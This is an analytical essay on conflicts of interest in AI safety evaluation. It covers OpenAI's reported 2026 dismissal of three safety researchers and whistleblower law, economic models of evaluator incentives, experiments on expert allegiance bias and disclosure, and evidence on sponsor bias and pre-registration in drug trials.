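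OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times report for DoNews. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. By the end of October, it had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from members of Congress that Constantin describes. OpenAI therefore does not always put launch dates first, but it made these concessions after a public failure, whereas the emails were sent before that failure.

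### Three dismissals

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

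Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, an outside evaluator, so part of his job was to tell it about his employer's failure. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety can catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

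The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote on X that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not.

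According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three published a four-page letter on October 8 to the company's Safety Advisory Group and two other bodies, the Mission Advisory Council and the Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a technology news site that had published an article on the subject on September 1. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models closely and to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see.

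OpenAI said in a post on X the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not say publicly what any of them had done.

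More details came out later that month. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

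### Weighing the two accounts

Much of this evidence fits either story. Two of the three had investigated the company's worst safety failure, which looks suspicious, but this overlap would also be expected if OpenAI's account were true, because people who deal with outside investigators handle a lot of sensitive information and have more opportunities to break the rules about it. A leaker might use disappearing messages, but many people also use them for ordinary privacy. They also remove the evidence that could have cleared the researchers or confirmed the charge.

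The two sides may agree on some of the facts. In the joint letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he did share something, and OpenAI may have thought he removed too little. In that case, he could honestly deny leaking even though the company believed he had broken its policy. Wang's case seems to be separate. She explained why she had access to the inbox, but that does not settle whether she was entitled to use it.

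OpenAI could strengthen its case by describing the violations, at least to a neutral party. It may have legal reasons not to do so in public, and employers often say little about why they dismiss people. The researchers' suspicion would be more convincing if one of them had lost their job soon after delivering an unwelcome test result, but no such result appears in the published accounts. The dismissals are therefore more relevant to how freely evaluators can discuss their findings than to whether OpenAI punishes them for those findings.

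OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its models and research secrets better against espionage, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024), he said the company gave him an official warning for this and questioned him about his views on safety before dismissing him. He also said the leak OpenAI accused him of was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Employees who know about both disputes will be more careful about what they send to outsiders, although two disputes do not establish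 a policy of retaliation.

### What colleagues may stop reporting

Even a fully justified dismissal can silence other people, because they act on what they believe about it. Staff at OpenAI know the company's rules, but most of them probably do not know exactly how the three researchers broke them. They may therefore avoid anything that resembles what the three were doing, including conversations with METR that the company wants them to have, and they will avoid more if the explanation for the dismissals is vaguer.

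Wang told her former colleagues on X that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why". She and the other two said that people at OpenAI had already become afraid to speak. They are well placed to hear this from friends, but they are also parties to the dispute. Nobody has measured the effect, and doing so would be hard because a concern that an employee keeps quiet leaves no record. Fewer reports to an internal hotline could mean that staff were frightened or that they had less to worry about.

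Even moderate fear could matter. If two evaluators notice a fault and each independently has a 90% chance of reporting it, the company misses it 1% of the time. If fear reduces that chance to 60%, the company misses it 16% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because people who read the same news and hear the same rumours tend to stay silent at the same time. Fear would also suppress mostly bad news, since an evaluator risks little by reporting that a safeguard works. The remaining reports would make the company look safer than it is.

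Deadlines and fear can reinforce each other. An evaluator who has had only a week to test a model usually has a suspicion rather than proof, and a suspicion is easier to withhold than proof.

### Protection for employees who speak up

OpenAI has had internal channels for some time. In June 2024 it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Anonymity is of limited use to evaluators, because if only four people have seen a test result, a manager who receives an anonymous complaint about it has only four people to consider. A channel also doesn't oblige anyone to act on a complaint. The two employees who warned about monitoring reached the top executives directly but did not get the monitoring they asked for, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI punished them.

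OpenAI's contracts also used to make it harder for staff to speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement terms for most former employees. Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In their letter to Altman, published by Senator Schatz's office, the senators asked whether employee agreements were stopping people from reporting risks to regulators, what OpenAI's non-retaliation policies were, and who received reports made through its channels for raising concerns. The last question matters because staff have little protection if their reports go to the executives in charge of the launch.

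Current and former staff of OpenAI and other AI companies had proposed stronger measures that June in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not go far enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks the staff worried about were not yet regulated.

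California has since filled part of this gap. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also forbids them to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and may make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

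This protects an evaluator who tells a manager or the attorney general that a model could help to kill many people, but it covers the situations in this section much less well. METR is a private organisation and not one of the recipients in SB 53, so telling it about a danger does not in itself earn protection. A programme manager such as Wang might have to argue that she counts as a person responsible for assessing or managing risk. An evaluator who complains only that a week is too short may not be reporting a specific danger, because the deadline kept them from finding one. A company that can point to several breaches of its information rules has a defence, whether or not those breaches were its real reason for a dismissal.

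On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman for a broader promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to Constantin, they also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31. They requested answers by November 13, but members of Congress writing on their own behalf cannot compel a company to answer.

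## Why one investigator with two duties searches less well: a model and an experiment

Nobody can rerun Anthropic's survey or OpenAI's launches with evaluators who have no stake in the answer, so we can't tell from those cases how much the stake mattered. Economists have modeled what a self-interested investigator would do under different kinds of pay. Psychologists have run experiments in which experts judged the same files, some believing they worked for one side and some for the other.

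### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

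In the simplest version of the model, the employee divides effort between two tasks and finds them equally tiring. On a fixed salary, the employee will work willingly up to some limit and doesn't mind how the effort is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. If the employer pays a bonus on the measured task, every hour moved to that task earns more, so the other task gets no effort. If the neglected task is essential, the best bonus is zero, even when the employer can measure the measured task well and the employee doesn't mind risk.

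In a more general version of the model, effort on one task can take less away from the other. A bonus for the measured task is then worthwhile if B₁ − B₂ × d is positive. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the effort the employee withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 5, a d of 0.5 gives 0.5, so a small bonus is justified, but a d of 1 gives −2, so no bonus is. If practice at one task makes the other easier, d is negative and a bonus increases effort on both.

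An AI lab can count the jailbreaks its staff fix, the evaluations they finish before a launch and the safety goals they meet. It can't easily measure how hard someone looked for a danger nobody had thought of, because a careful search that finds nothing can produce the same report as a careless one. If promotion follows the countable work, staff will put less effort into the open-ended search, even if nobody tells them to. But some work, such as building a better elicitation tool, improves both the routine tests and the open-ended search.

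The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Among makers of electronic components, for example, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. By that logic, people who look for unknown dangers should have a fixed salary. Giving them company shares partly defeats the purpose of a fixed salary, because the shares reward them for a successful launch.

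### Two searches that cancel each other

An investigator's tasks can also conflict because one result cancels the other. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses this conflict to explain why courts and governments so often give the two sides of a question to different people. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

Suppose a company plans by default to release a model to a limited group of customers. If it receives only evidence of danger, it holds the model back, and if it receives only evidence of safety, it releases the model to everyone. With both kinds of evidence or neither, it keeps to the default. A search for either kind succeeds with probability one half, independently of the other, and neither kind turns up without a search. The company cannot verify how hard anyone searched, so it pays an investigator an amount w only if the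 evidence changes the decision from the default.

An investigator who makes one search moves the decision with probability 0.5, so their expected pay is 0.5w. An investigator who makes both searches moves it only if exactly one of them succeeds, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second search therefore adds nothing to expected pay, however large w is. Paying different amounts for holding back and for full release doesn't help either, because an investigator who makes both searches collects each payment a quarter of the time, while one who searches only for the better-paid result collects that payment half the time.

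Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays one w if the company holds the model back and the other w if it releases the model to everyone. An advocate wins if their own search succeeds and their opponent's fails, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An advocate who doesn't search wins nothing, so searching raises their expected payment by 0.25w. If each advocate needs K to compensate for the effort of searching, a payment of 4K is just enough to make both search. Each receives it a quarter of the time, so the company pays 2K on average, exactly enough to compensate both advocates for their effort.

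With other probabilities of success, the numbers change:

| Chance that a search succeeds | Decision moves after one search | Decision moves after both searches by one person | Each advocate's chance of winning by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 16% |

When evidence is rare, two searches seldom turn up opposite findings, and one person will do both for enough money. If each search has a 20% chance of finding evidence, the second search raises the chance of payment by 12 percentage points, so w has to be at least K/0.12, or about 8.3K. The company pays w 32% of the time, or about 2.7K on average, compared with 2K for two advocates. When evidence is plentiful, with an 80% chance per search, the second search cuts the investigator's chance of payment from 80% to 32%.

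These figures assume that the investigator decides on both searches in advance. If they can search for one kind of evidence at a time, they will stop as soon as they find something, because a second finding could only cancel the first. If they find nothing, they still have reason to search for the other kind. This is close to selective follow-up, and here pay alone causes it. With probabilities of one half, both kinds of evidence are available a quarter of the time, and the company then acts on whichever kind the investigator happened to look for first. Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, find a similar effect when an expert's pay depends on whether a project succeeds. Their expert hesitates to gather a second signal "because it might conflict with the first one".

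An internal evaluator may have a more lopsided incentive than the investigator in this example, since a lab's staff tend to gain from a release and not from a delay. Suppose the evaluator receives a reward w only if the company releases the model to everyone. Searching only for evidence of safety earns 0.5w on average. Searching for evidence of danger as well takes more effort and halves the expected reward to 0.25w.

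### Where the advocates model fails for a lab

This case for advocates depends on the lab being unable to reward the search itself. A lab can log which tests its staff ran and how much computing power they spent on elicitation, and it can ask someone to repeat a result. If these records measure effort well, the lab can pay for the work whatever the decision, and the cancelling problem disappears. The records are less useful for judging whether the evaluator chose a revealing test. Even with better information, advocates may still be worth using, since *Partisan Advocates*, which lets pay depend on the information supplied, finds them cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

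Evidence for and against safety doesn't always cancel out either. If a model has once produced working instructions for a weapon, a hundred tests in which it refused will not restore confidence. If evidence of danger always outweighs evidence of safety, doing both searches moves the decision 75% of the time, so an investigator who receives w for any move gains 0.25w from the extra search. But an evaluator who gains only from full release still loses by looking for danger.

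AI companies also don't usually pay staff according to individual release decisions. A lab could assign one team to argue for caution, but team members who held shares would still gain from the launch. The model assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, and it leaves out the professional pride and fear of catastrophe that lead many evaluators to look for danger without any reward.

Advocates may also collude. Gromb and Martimort show that two experts serve an employer better than one if everybody acts independently, but that one is better if the experts can coordinate with each other and the employer can also make private deals with them. Experts can coordinate when nobody can restrict communication between them, and private deals are possible when the employer cannot commit to publishing their reports. Colleagues in one company talk regularly, and the company usually decides what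 to publish. Two nominally separate teams may therefore protect a lab much less than the simple model suggests.

An early discovery can also discourage further searching. If the advocate for caution finds a danger early, the advocate for release can at best bring the company back to its default, which earns them nothing, so they have no reason to continue. Beniers and colleagues show that the company can address this by also paying for the default, which costs more, or by having the advocates search one after the other and basing the second one's reward on what the first one found. Searching in turn takes longer, which is a problem for a lab with a launch date.

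### Experts who believed they had a side

These models assume that people calculate how to respond to incentives. Psychologists have tested whether merely working for one side changes an expert's judgement. In US cases about whether to keep a sex offender in custody after their sentence ends, experts' risk scores tended to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, and experts may choose which side to work for. Neal (2016) found signs that evaluators strongly opposed to the death penalty may work selectively for the defence in capital cases.

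To separate selection from allegiance, researchers had to assign experts to sides at random. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by deceiving forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered experts free training in two ways of scoring offenders if they agreed to return for paid consulting at $100 a file. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned three weeks later. A retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with them, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. They then all scored the same three files from real cases, and some scored a fourth file on an offender with very few psychopathic traits. Only four people guessed that the job was a sham. Arbiyah and colleagues (2023), in *The use of alternative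 scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, report randomised groups of 50 for the prosecution and 49 for the defence.

On the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits that requires a good deal of judgement, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's for each of the three main files. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. Experts often treat 30 points as the threshold for dangerousness, so a six-point difference can change how a court sees an offender. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, a more structured instrument, with comparably large gaps in 18 to 20% of pairs.

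The largest effect in the experiment was d = 0.85, meaning the two groups' average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if their side made no difference. Experience, speciality and attitudes to sex offenders did not explain the gaps. Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed a bias.

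The experiment compared the two sides without a neutral group, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The experts worked only from files and never interviewed an offender. They also spent only fifteen minutes with a lawyer, which is a weak influence compared with months on a real case or years as an employee. However, real experts expect cross-examination and may be more careful because of it. Opposing experts in court are at least biased in opposite directions, whereas a lab's internal evaluators all work for the same side.

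Later experiments on a related task, judging whether a child's allegation of sexual abuse is credible, have given mixed results. Sauerland and colleagues (2020) found that students who received a letter from the defence rated the allegation as less reliable than students who received one from the prosecution, with an effect size of 0.47. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same case file with 205 students and did not find the effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recruited 159 people with training in such assessments. The side that hired them made no statistically significant difference to their credibility ratings, but people working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than people working for the alleged victim's lawyer, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference was barely statistically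 significant.

The letters in these studies named a client but also contained arguments, and so did the lawyer's talk in Murrie's experiment, so some of the effect may have come from the arguments rather than from having a client. An AI company's staff experience both influences together, since they work for the company and hear its arguments every day.

The experiments make allegiance bias credible, particularly where a task leaves room for judgement, but they don't give a figure that applies to a lab. An automated test with a fixed scoring rule is more like the Static-99R, while deciding whether a model could replace a researcher takes more judgement, as scoring the PCL-R does. Even a fixed rule leaves choices about how to present a score. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, from Palo Alto University, describes a survey of 109 evaluators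 in which those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting the score in ways that conveyed the lowest possible risk.

### Deliberate shading and sincere bias

When the experts in Murrie's experiment later saw how their scores compared, they tended to think that other kinds of people were prone to bias. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected the experienced. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which evaluators similarly saw more bias in their peers than in themselves, and suggested willpower and introspection as remedies. These answers are only weak evidence that the experts did not knowingly adjust their scores to please a client, since a dishonest expert would also deny being biased.

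Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested this more directly in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants played auditors who valued a company on behalf of its buyer or its seller. They gave a public valuation and a private one, and earned more if the private one was close to that of impartial experts. Anyone deliberately skewing the public figure should have dropped the bias in private. But the private valuations were also biased towards the client, which suggests that participants believed their own biased figures. They were playing a role for modest sums, whereas working auditors can gain more by pleasing a client and also risk greater losses from a lawsuit.

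Deliberate shading is a choice, so heavier penalties, a greater chance of detection and protection for colleagues who report it should reduce it. These deterrents do much less to reduce sincere bias, because evaluators with a sincere bias believe they are already following the rules. Blinding, pre-registration and external verification help more, because they don't rely on the evaluator to notice the bias. They also make deliberate shading harder, so a lab can adopt them without knowing which kind of bias it has.

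Staff can be biased without realizing it, which also limits what a company can learn by asking them. Holden Karnofsky's view that pressure did not lead Anthropic into unreasonable decisions may be right, but an honest person could hold that view even if it were wrong.

Telling people to consider the opposite conclusion is an easier remedy, but results have been mixed. In a study by Rassin (2018) that Arbiyah and colleagues describe, people became less convinced of the main suspect's guilt when they worked through on paper how the evidence fitted another culprit, but not when they only read about another suspect. Sauerland and colleagues asked people to look for evidence on both sides, and in another experiment gave them three possible scenarios, but neither reduced the bias. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants fill in a grid comparing each piece of evidence with three hypotheses,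 which made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they stressed.

### Disclosing a conflict

Disclosure is also easy, and companies often prefer it because nobody has to give up the conflicting interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated its value with help from advisers who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Those paid for high estimates gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the participants knew about their incentive. The participants discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

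The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel that an honest warning has freed them from the duty to be fair. The same team again found harmful effects of disclosure in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Other experiments suggest that the harm from disclosure depends on the setting. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced biased advice when the people receiving it could punish the adviser. Sunita Sah (2019) found that disclosure could also reduce bias when advisers saw putting the client first as part of their professional role, because it reminded them of that duty. A lab's evaluators work in conditions closer to these than the strangers in the coin-jar experiment did. The evaluators publish repeatedly, and METR and other informed critics can damage a company's reputation.

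But readers of a system card already know who employs the evaluators, and repeating it doesn't help them judge the size or direction of the bias. Anthropic's critics learned much more from the first answers its staff gave in a survey.

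## Drug trials: sponsors, blinding and pre-registration

Drug companies have tested their own products for so long that researchers can measure how this affects the results. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that companies pay for about 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. The manufacturer usually designs the trial, pays the doctors who run it and keeps the data. But since 1962 manufacturers have had to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before they can sell it.

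### Where a sponsor's interest can enter

In a randomised trial, doctors assign patients by chance to the new drug or to a comparator, which may be a placebo or an existing drug. With enough patients, the groups start out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. But a sponsor can still influence decisions about what to compare, how to measure it and whether to publish, without inventing any data.

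A sponsor can test its drug against a weak competitor, and Oostrom found that makers of psychiatric drugs tended to do this. The choice of doses and patients can also affect the result. In 1996 an independent review of earlier trials concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The researchers on that trial complained that earlier studies had used inadequate doses of the comparison antidepressant, while critics of the trial said its patients were too ill for the herb to help.

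A sponsor who can choose the outcome measure after seeing the results also has an advantage. A depression trial can measure mood on several scales and at several dates. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and the measures are independent, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to work on at least one of ten. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the sponsor's advantage is still large.

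Analysts also have to decide how to treat patients who leave early, who made up 29% of the average group in Oostrom's trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that failed on their planned analysis. That analysis showed no significant benefit even when the trials were combined. The only article about them pooled the two trials and used a different method for the dropouts, which made the result significant. It reported the separate failures on the fifth page of its results section.

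Finally, a company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Most of the trials doctors read favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials, and 364 of them (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. Company staff alone analysed the data in 123 of the trials, and outsiders could readily get the data from only five. Doctors tend to cite trials of drugs that work, so the 89% overstates how often sponsors succeed, and it doesn't measure how much of their success comes from bias.

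### Sponsored and independent trials compared

In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in which Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers comparing company-funded research with other research. Together these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

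Cochrane found that company-funded studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of other studies had favourable results, about 64% of company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies. On side effects, Cochrane had only four papers, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

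Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the bias. Cochrane found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how well researchers had randomised patients or followed them up, and the company-funded studies reported satisfactory blinding more often. A reviewer using a standard methods checklist would therefore have missed the bias.

As with experts in court, selection could explain part of this gap, since companies may mainly pay for trials of drugs they already know to be good. Oostrom dealt with this by comparing trials of the same two drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

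Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the other treatment was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. The gap was larger for some drugs. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 16 percentage points in trials its maker sponsored (47% of patients on the drug got substantially better, compared with 31% on placebo) and two points in the other trials (25% compared with 23%).

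The gap was larger when Oostrom compared one company's trials with another's (0.25) than when she compared company trials with independent ones (0.16). This would be expected if each company's trials favored its own drug, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it. The overall effect fell to 0.10 when she gave larger trials more weight, and it was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

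All these trials were double-blind, meaning roughly that neither the patients nor the people treating and assessing them knew who was getting which drug. Blinding therefore had not removed the sponsor's advantage. Oostrom also could not explain the advantage by differences in dose, trial length or the patients' age and illness, though her estimate is consistent with trial design explaining up to 45% of it.

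Selective publication explained more of the sponsorship effect. When a drug's maker was involved in a trial, a one-standard-deviation increase in the drug's measured advantage made publication about 15 percentage points more likely. Without the maker's involvement, the same increase raised the chance by only three points, which was not statistically significant. Oostrom knew of 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the sample reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. But many more were probably missing, since the sample contained results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the sample contained one in four of the trials carried out, and the missing ones resembled the known unpublished ones, publication bias would explain about 90% of the effect. This estimate is rough because nobody can check whether the missing trials do resemble the known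 ones.

### Antidepressants in the journals and in the FDA's files

In 2008, Turner and colleagues looked for the missing trials by comparing the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles. A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must report all its mid- and late-stage trials of that drug to the FDA, which receives the plans before the trials start. The company therefore can't easily hide a trial from the FDA or change a trial's main outcome unnoticed.

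The FDA had judged about half of the 74 antidepressant trials positive, and nearly all of these appeared in journals. Of the 37 others, only four were published in a form that agreed with the FDA's judgment. The rest were either unpublished or presented as positive. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that more than nine in ten trials had succeeded. The share of trials left unpublished also varied widely between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, it was 23 of 74 overall, but 60% for sertraline and zero for fluoxetine.

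The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so selective publication inflated the apparent benefit by about a third. The drugs still worked better than placebo on average, but less well than doctors would have concluded from the journals.

In 2022 the team repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published accurately, six were unpublished, and two were the desvenlafaxine trials in the pooled article. The share of unsuccessful trials reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. The drugs' effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a fifth higher. This difference disappeared when the team included only doses that the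 FDA had clearly approved. The team found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

The improvement followed new rules on registering trials and reporting their results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but they point out that antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, so companies might have become more open even without the rules.

### Pre-registration

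Researchers pre-register a drug trial and its main outcome on a public website before enrolling patients. The record can reveal that a trial was never published or that its main outcome was changed. This works only if the record dates from before the researchers could know the results, and if somebody compares it with the published article and objects to any differences.

The US opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. Then a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish trials that began in July 2005 or later only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and led to a public database of results.

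*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

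Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because the later researchers had positive results that they could not present as their main result.

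But other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. The institute became more closely involved in designing trials. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had less to add. Journals also began to ask for fuller reporting. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, readers can't use the data to separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

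The trials' main outcomes had also changed. By Kaplan and Irvin's list, ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This change doesn't explain the whole decline, because even among trials that counted such events, the share with a significant benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

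Large trials often find no significant benefit. Of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 showed one on the main outcome. Null results can also become more common when the registration rules stay the same. In 2026 *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* reported that the share of non-significant results in 35 fertility trials rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025. Journals required registration throughout, but the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period had only five trials, so this is weak evidence, but trial size and other features can change at the same time as registration rules.

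Oostrom's comparison is more relevant to conflicts of interest because it measures the sponsor's advantage rather than the overall success rate. That advantage was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards. Among pre-registered trials it was about zero. However, researchers had pre-registered only 12% of the sample, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials was significant only at the looser 10% level. Rules and attitudes about reporting results were also changing in these years.

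Other evidence supports this but is not conclusive. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of similar treatments. Those registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examined drug trials conducted before approval and found, among those that were not pre-registered, a sudden jump in the number of results at the 5% significance threshold. Chance would not explain such a jump, but selective reporting or adjusting the analysis until the result is significant would.

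Many researchers also ignored the rules. Of the 133 trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample that started in July 2005 or later, researchers registered only 69 on time. They registered 11 after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome, when they could already have known the result, and 22 not at all.

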